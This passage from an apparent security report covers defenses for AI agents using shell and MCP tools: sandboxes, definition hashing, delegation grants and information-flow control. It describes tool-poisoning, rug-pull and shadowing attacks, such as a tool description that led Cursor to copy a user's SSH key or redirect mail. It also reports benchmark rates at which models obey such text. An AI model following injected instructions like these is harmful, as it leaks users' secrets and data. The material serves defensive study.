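The average of 217 applies only to reading. A list needs 180 more commands on average, and 603 at most, to close the gaps for every operation it blocks. The overall average is presumably lower because many lists don't block reading. The counts may include several forms of the same command, since the paper's comparison of versatile and single-purpose commands covers only 144 commands.

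Naming each command to block might work for permission changes, where the average list lacks three commands. For reading files, it looks hopeless. Some lists block reading completely, but the best of the others misses 200 commands, so the complete ones probably use a very broad pattern instead of naming each program. A complete list of names would also be out of date as soon as somebody installed another program that can print a file.

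### Alternatives to a denylist

Slides from UT Austin on agent permissions distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask for permission. A command denylist is meant to limit what the agent can access by checking the text of its commands. The alternatives control either which programs can start or what a running program can access.

**Narrow typed tools.** The company can remove the shell and offer a `run_tests` tool whose only argument is one of four test suites. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names the whole shell tool hides it from the model. The agent can then start only the commands a developer chose, and a schema check is enough to enforce this. As with prewritten database queries, each new need requires a new tool. The restriction is also weaker for a coding agent, because if the agent can edit a test, it can write one that opens `.env` and prints it.

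**Allowlists that include arguments.** A Claude Code rule without an asterisk, such as `npm test`, permits exactly one command, so an unknown program can't match it. However, adding even a harmless option triggers a prompt or a refusal. Replacing the arguments with an asterisk reduces the prompts, but if the program runs other programs, the rule approves whatever follows its name. Claude Code also has a mode that refuses every call it would otherwise ask about, but commands on its read-only list still run in that mode, so `.env` still needs a deny rule. As with the typed tool, the allowlist doesn't control the test code that the command runs.

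**Operating-system sandboxes.** A sandbox limits what the running process can do, regardless of the command's text. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code it also covers any scripts and programs the command starts. If the sandbox denies access to `.env`, none of the 200 or so programs can open the file. The sandbox also stops commands from changing Claude Code's own settings, since such changes might give them more access.

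This protection depends on configuration. The sandbox is off by default, and if a component is missing, commands run unsandboxed unless the operator requires the sandbox. Some tools, including Docker and most database drivers, don't work inside it. An operator can exclude them, but they then run with the user's full access. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside, and a matching allow rule approves the retry without a prompt. Operators can turn these retries off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

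**Restricted file and network access.** By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files with credentials, usually without a prompt, so the company has to list `.env` as a file to block. It can also list the websites that commands may contact, so that a command that obtains a key some other way has fewer places to send it. The network filter checks the site's name and doesn't normally inspect encrypted contents, so if the company permits a large code-hosting site, a command could upload a secret there.

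Claude Code can also mask a secret. On Linux, a sandboxed command reads a copy of `.env` with a placeholder in place of the key. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real key into requests to approved sites, so the command can use the service without holding the key. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this, and that feature is still experimental. If the pattern meant to find the key in the file matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the file readable by default.

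**Disposable environments.** The company can run the entire agent in a container or virtual machine that it deletes after the task. According to Anthropic, this puts the built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks behind the same boundary as the shell. The agent can then damage only the copy of the project inside and anything it can reach over the network. Somebody has to build and update the container, and check the agent's work before copying it out.

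### Five ways to reach the secrets file

The controls cover different routes to `.env`. The table shows which of five routes each control covers when used alone, based on Anthropic's documentation. The container holds the whole agent and a copy of the project without `.env`.

| Route | Six command rules | Rule against reading `.env` | Sandbox that denies `.env` | Container without `.env` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
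| `cat .env` in the shell | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| A standard program that the six rules omit | Miss | Stop if Claude Code recognizes it | Stop | Stop |
| A script that the agent wrote | Miss | Miss | Stop | Stop |
| Claude Code's built-in file reader | Miss | Stop | Miss | Stop |
| A local MCP server that can read files | Miss | Miss | Miss | Stop |

The sandbox restricts only shell commands, so it doesn't stop the built-in file reader. The company therefore needs both the sandbox and the rule against reading the file, but it has to write only the rule, because Claude Code adds the paths in such rules to the sandbox's restrictions. The University of Vermont tells its staff that they can't override a deny rule set by administrators but can widen what the sandbox may read. A company that relies on the sandbox should therefore also lock the setting that controls what it may read.

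With this combination in place, the six command rules add no protection for the file. They might still be useful because their error message could point the agent to `sample.env`, but the company can't rely on them to stop someone who controls the agent's commands.

Only the container stops all five routes, because there is no secret in it to read. Keeping secrets out is harder if the tests need a database, and masking won't help much, since most database drivers can't use the proxy. The simplest solution is to give the container its own test database, with a password that works nowhere else.

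## Poisoned and changed tool descriptions

A model reads tool descriptions before choosing a tool, so anyone who can write a description can influence the agent's later calls, including calls to other servers' tools. Rules for queries and commands check a call only after the agent has written it.

### Before the first call

*Jumping the line* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, calls this "line jumping" because a malicious server can influence the model before anyone runs any of the server's tools.

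Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the effect on Cursor, a coding agent. The researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also took a free-text note, and its description contained instructions to copy the user's private SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) into that note. Cursor followed the instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog didn't display the whole note, so the user could approve the call without seeing the key.

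The call matched the schema, which specified two integers and a string. A schema check can't distinguish an ordinary note from a private key. A gateway could scan the arguments for credentials, but Invariant Labs warns that an attacker can easily have the model encode the data first.

In a second experiment, a trusted server offered a mail tool, and the malicious server again offered the adding tool, this time with a false rule about the mail tool in its description. Cursor then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. Cursor never had to call the malicious tool. A gateway would have had even less to check than in the first experiment, because it would have received an ordinary call to a trusted tool, with a well-formed address.

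Showing users the full arguments would help in both experiments. A year later, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven major MCP clients and found that most still did too little to validate descriptions or show users the arguments.

### Four cases

Attackers can misuse descriptions in four ways, and each gives the gateway something different to check.

| Case | What the attacker does | What the gateway can check |
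|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (tool poisoning) | Puts instructions to the model in a description from the start | The text itself |
| Change after approval (rug pull) | Adds the instructions once someone has approved the tool | The new definition against the approved one |
| Influence across servers (shadowing) | Writes text on one server that alters how the model uses another server's tool | Text that refers to other servers' tools |
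| Misleading name (squatting) | Gives a tool the same name as a trusted one, or a similar name | Which server offers the tool, and which names are already in use |

Microsoft describes an attack pattern, without naming a victim, in which a tool changes after it has been approved. In its example, a finance department's agent uses an outside company's server to validate suppliers' bank details. An update keeps the tool's name and visible summary but adds instructions to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and send a summary of them with the next lookup. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the data and the server returns a plausible answer. The agent has permission for every step.

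A tool's name or description can mislead a user or model without containing hidden instructions. In an example from *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), an attacker copies a trusted document scanner's name, description and schema, and falsely lists the same company as its provider. The user or the model then has to choose between two entries that look identical. In a milder version from *MCP-DPT* (2026), the attacker describes a tool as the most accurate or as suitable for every task so that the model prefers it to safer ones.

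Papers use these names inconsistently. *ETDI* uses "tool poisoning" for the copied scanner, while *MCPGuard* (2025) uses "shadowing" both for two tools with the same name and for text that imposes rules on other tools. Testing a vendor's claim to stop "tool poisoning" therefore requires a definition of the term.

### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models follow poisoned tool descriptions. The benchmark, which Zhao and colleagues used to test ClawGuard, has 1,348 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. In each case, the model receives the server's genuine tools plus one poisoned tool, then a harmless request from a user. An attack succeeds if the model writes a call to a genuine tool that would carry out the attacker's instruction.

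| Type of attack | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated function | The user asks for the time, and the description of a clock tool demands that the model first read a private file | 36.7% |
| Background rule | The user asks for a new file, and an unrelated tool's description demands a "security check" before any file operation | 26.7% |
| Altered argument | The user asks to send an email, and an unrelated tool's description substitutes another recipient | 46.7% |

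The figure for imitated functions is doubtful, because the rates in the paper's results table average about 31 percent. The case counts for the three types add up to 1,497 rather than 1,348. Neither problem changes the ranking of the three types much, and altered arguments clearly work best. They are also the hardest for a gateway to notice, since the agent calls the tool the user wanted and only one value is wrong.

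Across 20 model settings (some models appear twice, with and without reasoning), attacks succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average. The rates ranged from 5.1 percent for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3 percent of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the attacker's instruction.

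In 18.9 percent of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox counts this as a failure because such a call is more conspicuous, but it may still serve an attacker who runs that tool's server. MCPTox also records only the calls that models propose, so some of its successes might have failed at a real server or gateway.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is stronger for reasoning than for size. Turning on reasoning raised the attacks' average success rate across four sizes of Qwen3 from 15 to about 45 percent, but the 14-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the 8-billion-parameter one.

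The wording of the instruction also matters. When Wang and colleagues moved attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark for injection through tool results, into tool descriptions, the success rate fell almost to zero. They explain that an instruction in a tool result is the last thing the model has read, while a tool description is one of many, and an instruction there must specify when to act and give a plausible reason. A tester who copies injection texts into descriptions would therefore get a low success rate that is weak evidence of security.

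### Newer models and divided instructions

All the models in MCPTox date from 2025 or earlier. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) includes newer ones, but it tests tools that web pages offer to agents in a browser rather than ordinary MCP servers. Five of its attacks relied on a tool's wording. Averaged over those five, GPT-5.4 called the malicious tool in 37 percent of tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 36 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18 percent. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39 percent between them. Newer models are somewhat harder to steer with text, but the rates for single attacks still ranged from 0 to 78 percent.

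*When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports much higher rates. Attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 81 percent of the time when the instruction came from a newly introduced tool, and nearly always when it came from a familiar one, such as a standard file reader. If that difference holds generally, a change to an approved tool is more dangerous than a new malicious tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates on this benchmark were also 81 and nearly 100 percent, but its rate on MCPTox was 34 percent. These rates therefore depend heavily on the attack texts and aren't reliable estimates of real-world risk.

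Scoring errors can matter as much. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own poisoning experiment and found that the grading program could record a successful attack only if the run had a poisoned description, so the same harmless behavior counted as an attack in that run and as normal in a run without one. After they removed this flaw, 58 supposed attacks turned out to be authorized work. Out of 180 distinct requests, three transfers of protected data and one unauthorized forwarding remained. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), which covers 12 widely used agent frameworks, avoids part of the problem by checking whether the tool ran and whether a separate server received the data.

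Attackers can also divide an instruction among several descriptions. *ShareLock* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them can reconstruct it, but any fewer reveal nothing about it. Each description contains one harmless-looking piece, and a later server update adds the trigger that leads the model to combine them. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on average, and scanners of tool descriptions detected it less often than attacks that used a single tool. A scanner that examines one description at a time cannot find the divided instruction, but a gateway that compares definitions might catch the update that adds the trigger.

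### Approving and comparing definitions

The best protection against later changes is to approve one version of each tool and have the gateway store its hash, a short value computed from the text that changes if even one character does. Each time the server lists its tools, the gateway recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. The hash should cover the name, the description, any annotations and the whole schema, including the text attached to each argument. The gateway should put the fields in a fixed order before hashing them, so that a server that only reorders them doesn't set off a false alarm.

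A different hash shows that something changed but not what, so the gateway should also keep the approved text to show a reviewer the difference. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes mcp-context-protector, a gateway that does this. It blocks a new server completely and withholds its descriptions from the model until the user has reviewed them. If a tool is later changed or added, the gateway blocks only that tool, but if the server's general instructions to the model change, it blocks the whole server.

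The comparison has to happen at every listing, because a scan at installation misses anything that arrives in an update. Totten (2026) points out in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You* that the operator of a remote server can rewrite its descriptions at any time without notifying the client. Totten works for the gateway vendor Zuplo and acknowledges that Zuplo's gateway didn't yet make this comparison automatically.

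Comparing a tool description with its approved version doesn't catch instructions that were already there at approval, and the reviewer may not have been able to see them. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) studies characters that are invisible on the approval screen but still reach the model. The approval screen should therefore make invisible characters visible, as mcp-context-protector does with terminal control codes.

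Frequent server updates can trigger many alerts. Trail of Bits warns that users who receive too many may start missing signs of an attack or turn the gateway off, and suggests that organizations whose servers change often have security engineers review the changes centrally. Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed tool description as strictly as a changed system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

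### Names, scans, signatures and shorter lists

Each of the other controls covers part of the problem.

**Separate names.** If the gateway puts the server's name in front of each tool's name, two servers can both offer `search` without a call going to the wrong one. The gateway has to assign the prefix itself, because a server can claim any name. Prefixes prevent collisions but not shadowing, since the model still reads all the descriptions together and one server's description can refer to another's tool by its full name. Similar-looking server names can still mislead the person who installs the servers.

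**Text scanning** checks descriptions for commands to the model, mentions of credentials, or references to other tools. It can catch crude attacks when a tool is first listed and there is no earlier version to compare. But many honest descriptions also contain commands, such as an instruction to look up a customer before changing an order, so a strict scanner will block useful tools. Attackers can also leave out obvious attack phrases, which gives a scanner less to match and may barely reduce their success. In MCPTox, adding such phrases raised the average success rate by less than three percentage points, and putting an "important" label in front of the instruction made Claude 3.7 Sonnet much less likely to follow it.

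**Signed definitions.** *ETDI* proposes that a tool's provider sign each version of its definition, so that a client can verify the provider and require new approval after a change. This would expose the copied document scanner, because the attacker couldn't sign as the real company. However, unlike mcp-context-protector, it requires servers, clients and providers to manage cryptographic keys. A valid signature also doesn't make the text safe if the provider is malicious or an attacker has broken into the provider's systems.

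A gateway such as Zuplo's can pass on only the tools a task needs and refuse calls to the rest. The agent then doesn't see the unused tools' descriptions. If a gateway had filtered out the malicious adding tool, it couldn't have affected Cursor's mail. Filtering can't protect the agent from a poisoned description in a tool the task needs.

### Changed behavior behind the same description

None of these controls covers a server whose code changes while its description stays the same. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed tool that reads text from scanned documents through an outside service. The tool works as advertised, but it also keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and adds it to the next request, which should contain only an invoice. The service is allowed to receive invoices but not salaries. Signature and allowlist checks don't stop the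 leak, because the signature is valid and the service is on the allowlist.

Aun and colleagues ran this tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defense from Meta that limits which files and network addresses a tool can reach. It blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address but missed the hidden salary sheet in every trial, under all seven configurations. Among 91 generated variants, an address allowlist stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own machine but none of the 20 that used a permitted address.

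The proposed remedy limits the data the tool can leak. For every call, it starts fresh copies of the tool from a process that has never held user data, gives each copy only the data its destination may receive, and then discards the copies. Tests detected no leak in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives leaked data in 5.9 to 74.5 percent of runs. Simple calls took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The remedy works only if the company runs the tool itself, so it doesn't help with a remote server.

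### Calls that change meaning

A changed tool definition can also cause harm when no one is acting maliciously. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports an example from GitHub's MCP server. A call that creates a repository without setting the `private` field makes a private repository in version 1.4 but a public one in version 1.3.

Suppose the model wants a private repository and correctly leaves the field out because version 1.4's definition defaults to private. While the call waits for approval, an operator returns the server to version 1.3, which defaults to public. The approved call then runs unchanged but requests a public repository. An ordinary MCP call doesn't identify the definition the model read when writing it. Gateways that hold calls for review make this mismatch more likely because they allow more time for the server to change.

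Kim and Kang reproduced the reversal with the unmodified releases, recording the requests locally instead of creating real repositories. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Sol and an artificial tool, a default value changed while a call waited for permission, and all 12 delayed calls had the effect of the new default. Comparing tool definitions the next time the tools are listed would protect later calls, but not a call that is already waiting. It also misses changes made only to a tool's code. For example, two versions of a reference server for the Git version-control program had the same relevant definition, but the older one created a file in response to a call that the newer one rejected.

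The remedy, which Kim and Kang call formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the server version that the model had in view:

1. The host keeps the definition that the model read, with a signed record of the program version behind it.
2. When the model writes a call, the host attaches this record outside the arguments, where the model can't alter it.
3. The gateway sends the call to that program version as long as it is available.
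4. After the operator retires that version, the gateway may use one replacement. The host must have recorded the replacement when the model wrote the call, with evidence that this particular call stays within its permitted effects.
5. A final check confirms the program's identity just before the call takes effect. If any condition fails, the agent has to write a new call and obtain any necessary approval again.

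Kim and Kang compared this with simpler policies by retiring version 1.4 in favor of version 1.3 while six approved calls were waiting. Three of the calls set `private` to true, and three left it out.

| Policy | Completed, `private` set to true | Completed, `private` left out | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse the replacement for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
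| Accept the replacement for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The experiment repeated two calls three times, which is enough to demonstrate the mechanism but not to establish an error rate. To provide the evidence about effects, someone must also write and review a profile for each tool. Four such profiles handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes, and the other three releases needed further review. The checks add less than a millisecond on one machine, but about 10 milliseconds in a replicated setup, where throughput under load fell to 63 percent of the unprotected rate.

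An easier precaution is to make the model fill in every field that affects security. A repository call with `private` set to true meant the same thing in both versions, so a gateway could require that field even though GitHub's schema doesn't. This helps only with fields that someone thought of in advance.

### A mail tool that changes on Friday

On Monday, the invoice company approves a mail tool that takes a recipient, a subject and a body. On Friday, the server lists the tool with one more optional field, `bcc`, which sends a copy that the other recipients can't see:

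```json
{
  "to":      { "type": "string", "format": "email" },
  "subject": { "type": "string" },
  "body":    { "type": "string" },
  "bcc":     { "type": "string", "format": "email" }
}
```

The description now also includes an instruction to copy every message to an outside address, supposedly for record-keeping. An employee then asks the agent to mail the overdue list to Dana. The table shows how each control performs on its own. It also includes a case in which the server's operator secretly copies the mail without changing the definition.

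| Control | Friday's new definition | Call with the outside address in `bcc` | Server copies the mail secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of Monday's definition | Holds the tool for review | Blocks it, because the tool is on hold | Misses it |
| Text scanner | May flag the instruction | Doesn't check calls | Misses it |
| Schema check against Friday's schema | Doesn't check descriptions | Allows it | Misses it |
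| Schema check against Monday's schema, extra fields forbidden | Doesn't check descriptions | Blocks it | Misses it |
| Grant that limits `to` | Doesn't check descriptions | Allows it | Misses it |
| Grant that limits every recipient field | Doesn't check descriptions | Blocks it | Misses it |

The hash check comes first and doesn't depend on the wording, but it protects only until somebody approves the change. A reviewer might well approve it, since blind copies are normal in email and companies archive their messages. The gateway would then store Friday's hash and schema, and both checks would allow the call.

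After that, only the grant on all recipients blocks the outside address, because a tool description can't authorize sending mail there. The grant must cover `bcc` as a recipient field, so the gateway should refuse any new field until someone decides which rules apply to it.

The attacker could also leave the mail tool unchanged and use the web search tool's description to instruct the agent to replace Dana's address in `to` with the outside address. The mail tool's hash and schema would stay the same, so a comparison would raise an alarm only if it also covered the search tool. A grant that limits recipients would block this call too. If the server itself copies the mail, rules about calls can't prevent it, and the company has to decide whether to trust the server's operator with the overdue list at all.

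## Delegation between agents and data passed between calls

So far, one agent has made every call, and the gateway has checked each call against that agent's grants. When one agent asks another to act, the second agent sends the call to the gateway, and its grants may be much broader than the first agent's.

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, lost its billing records. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

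Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, its own license and its user, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way to choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are tokens that identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file without already having one.

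### A calendar agent and a mail agent

Suppose Dana asks a calendar agent to move Thursday's budget meeting and tell the six attendees. The calendar agent has no mail tool, so it asks a mail agent to email them. The mail agent can read Dana's mailbox and write to anyone, because other tasks require that access.

An outside guest has added text to the invitation, telling any agent that reads it to attach the latest salary review and copy the note to another address. The calendar agent includes these instructions in its request to the mail agent, which finds the review in Dana's mailbox and sends it. If the gateway checks only the mail agent's grants, it will allow both the read and the send.

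The mail agent might not question the request. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model it tested ran a harmful command when another agent asked it to. Newer models may refuse more often, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so the weakness may persist.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) argues that the root cause is subtasks receiving more authority than they need and keeping it too long, not prompt injection alone.

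### What the gateway has to know

To judge the mail agent's call, the gateway needs a record of the delegation as well as the call itself.

| Fact | Value in the example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original user | Dana | The agents could use rights that Dana doesn't have |
| Current caller | The mail agent, acting for the calendar agent | Another agent could use the grant |
| Task | Announce the meeting's new time | The grant could serve an unrelated request |
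| Resource | Mail to the six attendees | The note could go to an outside address |
| Expiry | Ten minutes, or the end of the task | A forgotten grant could remain usable |
| Authority at each step | No more than the previous step had | The mail agent could add its own broader rights |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states the rule for the last row. An agent may pass on a weaker capability than its own but never a stronger one, so the authority behind a call is the intersection of the whole chain:

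```
Dana:            read her mailbox; mail anyone
Calendar agent:  mail the six attendees (this task only)
Mail agent:      read Dana's mailbox; mail anyone

Intersection:    mail the six attendees
```

The intersection excludes the right to read the mailbox because the calendar agent never had it. The calendar agent does need a grant to have mail sent, even though it has no mail tool. If the company gave it only calendar rights, the intersection would be empty and the legitimate note could not be sent either. A hurried administrator might then fix this by checking only the last agent's grants, which would bring back the confused deputy problem.

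The gateway also needs evidence that the record is genuine. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires cryptographic proof that the authority at each step traces back to a grant from a person. Otherwise, an agent could falsely claim that Dana had asked. The macaroon, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* names as its closest predecessor, is one suitable credential. Each holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, but nobody can remove them.

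If a user cancels a task, agents already working on it have to stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that checking permissions only at the start misses later changes, and that helper agents can keep running after someone has shut down their supervisor. A gateway can limit the damage by checking permissions again at every call.

### What existing protocols supply

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access on a user's behalf. Its token exchange extension lets a program trade Dana's token for a new one that names both her and the agent acting for her. The new token can carry narrower permissions, but the standard doesn't require this, so the deployer has to configure the token service to narrow them.

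The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, standardizes how agents delegate tasks to each other. Agents publish their skills and login requirements, then exchange tasks and results in a common format. The receiving agent's operator still has to decide what each caller may do.

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth and cover the connection between a client and a server. Under these rules, a server accepts only tokens meant for it. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) notes that a client's self-reported name in an MCP request is not an authenticated identity. MCP also lets a server pause a call to request approval. If the call's saved state affects authorization, the server must protect it from tampering, but MCP only recommends tying that state to one user, one request and an expiry time.

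The company still has to write the rule that Dana's note may go only to the six attendees.

### Liu's eight invariants

Liu proposes eight invariants, conditions that should hold for every call regardless of what the model has read.

| Invariant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I1 | Text such as a tool description cannot grant permission |
| I2 | A person's approval cannot replace a missing grant |
| I3 | The check applies to the resource the tool will actually use, whatever the caller says it is |
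| I4 | A grant works only for the caller it names, who may be a delegate |
| I5 | A grant covers particular operations and resources, expires, and can be withdrawn |
| I6 | When data moves through a managed transfer, the destination must accept data with that label |
| I7 | Each refusal leaves a log record of that particular attempt |
| I8 | A call carries the information its protocol version requires, and an approval works once, for one request |

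Under I2, the salary review would stay in the mailbox even if Dana clicked "approve" without reading the request.

Liu built two systems that enforce all eight. HCP is a central runtime that keeps the grants, tasks and stored data together. It can give an agent a handle, a reference to stored data that works only for its recorded owner and for a limited time. The other system divides the same checks between a gateway and the service behind it. It uses an access control list and none of HCP's policy code. Comparing the two tests whether the protection depends on a central runtime.

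The main test has 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. Ten attacks target execution or data, for example by using another caller's handle. Two try to list tools that the policy hides, and six exploit protocol errors or saved state, such as by reusing an old approval. Scripts make all the calls, so the results don't depend on whether an attack would trick a model. For comparison, Liu included a setup with common connection controls, such as description scans, ownership checks and approval prompts.

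| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| No execution checks | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Connection controls, every prompt approved | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| Connection controls, every prompt declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| HCP | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Gateway and service | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

With every prompt declined, one more attack was inconclusive because it depends on reusing an earlier approval, and there was none. With every prompt approved, the connection controls refused one legitimate workflow, in which a delegate tried to read someone else's note, because the rule checked only whether the caller owned the note. An ownership check like the one for refunds therefore needs an exception for delegates with a valid grant.

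Liu wrote the invariants, both systems and the main test set, so any correct implementation should get a perfect score. That score shows that a gateway can enforce these rules as well as a central runtime can, but it doesn't show how well either would handle attacks designed by someone else.

Liu also removed 16 checks from HCP one at a time (an ablation) and reran the tests. Removing the comparison with grants let six attacks through, more than any other removal. Eight other removals each let through one or two. The remaining seven let none through, but separate tests showed that six of those seven checks mattered. Without the check behind I3, for example, a caller could read a note it had no right to by giving a false name for it. A system could therefore lack one of these six checks and still stop all 18 attacks. The seventh was the audit log, which records attacks but doesn't stop them.

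### Live models and latency

Liu next ran the systems with live models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work. The grants allowed all reads but only the writes that appear in the benchmark's solution to each task.

GPT-6.1 Sol encountered the planted instructions in 141 of 144 attack sessions and never tried to follow them, so those sessions don't test the rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved the attacker's goal four times without protection, once by sending the attacker money. The gateway blocked all seven harmful calls DeepSeek made in its sessions, and HCP blocked all three in its own. In a follow-up with three other models, the attacker revised its text after a failure, but none attempted the attacker's goal, even without protection.

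The grants also interfered with legitimate work. In the follow-up study's sessions without attacks, the models completed 68 of 69 tasks with no protection, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. Liu examined 241 denied writes from both studies and found that 219 differed in substance from the benchmark's solution, for instance in the date or recipient. Ignoring differences in format or capitalization wouldn't have allowed any of the 241.

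Liu concludes that the refusals weren't merely pedantic, but the drop in completed tasks suggests that some of the refused writes were what the user wanted, even though they differed from the one reference solution. The grants also came from an answer key, which a real company won't have.

The checks add negligible delay. Copying a file through a real MCP server took 2.28 milliseconds without them. The gateway added at most 0.10 milliseconds and HCP about 0.3 milliseconds, while a single request to GPT-6.1 Sol took 4.6 seconds. HCP uses more memory than the gateway because it keeps every task and log entry. Over 1,000 workflows, its memory use grew by 7.7 MB, compared with 0.7 MB for the gateway.

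### A permitted read and a permitted send

Liu also tested third-party software, including Microsoft's Playwright MCP server, which controls a web browser. Scripts made fixed calls under 132 combinations of task and protection. HCP and the gateway both blocked a write to a file that the grants didn't cover. But when a script read a secret and put it in an ordinary argument of a permitted call, both let the secret reach a file or web address.

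A per-call grant determines only whether an agent may make a particular call. If the agent may read a file and may send to an address, both calls run, and nothing in the send call shows where its text came from.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a data leak that involves no attacker. An agent preparing an executive summary reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both, and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent is allowed to make each of these calls, but the salaries were for internal use only. A search for copied text might not catch the leak, because the summary uses different words.

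To stop such leaks, the gateway has to know what data went into a call. One way is to label the data.

### Labels on data: Fides

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system from Microsoft that gives each piece of data two labels. One records who may read the data, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. Combined data carries the restrictions of all its sources. If Alice, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

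Fides applies two main policies to tool calls:

- An action with consequences may run only if trusted data led to it.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Under the first policy, an ordinary agent can do very little after reading an email from outside, because everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted. Fides therefore stores untrusted text in variables that the main model can refer to but not read. A separate model with no tools, called a quarantined model, can read them. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar:

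1. The main model fetches the emails, and Fides stores their text in variables.
2. The quarantined model reads them and answers only "true" or "false" to whether they contain a request.
3. The main model reads that answer, which is too short to carry an instruction.
4. The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The main model creates the event from that variable without reading it.

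An attacker could still put a false meeting on the calendar, but couldn't make the agent send mail.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against Fides. With the checks, none succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases they considered harmless or wrongly scored. The checks thus provided the security, while the variables were meant to keep the agent useful. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks completed.

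| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | Fides, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Fides did better than the ordinary agent with checks, but still lost about a third of the work. Some of the refusals were deliberate, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up the variables. With OpenAI's o1, Fides's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points, so current models would probably lose less.

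Fides's result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. In this test, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a company can't do for attacks it hasn't seen. Fides also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't address poisoned descriptions. It tracks only data that moves directly, so an attacker who can observe which tools the agent calls may still learn something from the order of the calls.

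### Plans made in advance: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses a quarantined model but sets the plan earlier. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. The program calls the quarantined model to extract information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the company's policies.

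Text in an email can therefore change a value in the program but can't add a step to it. If the program sends a summary to Julie, an injected instruction may distort the summary but can't add a second recipient.

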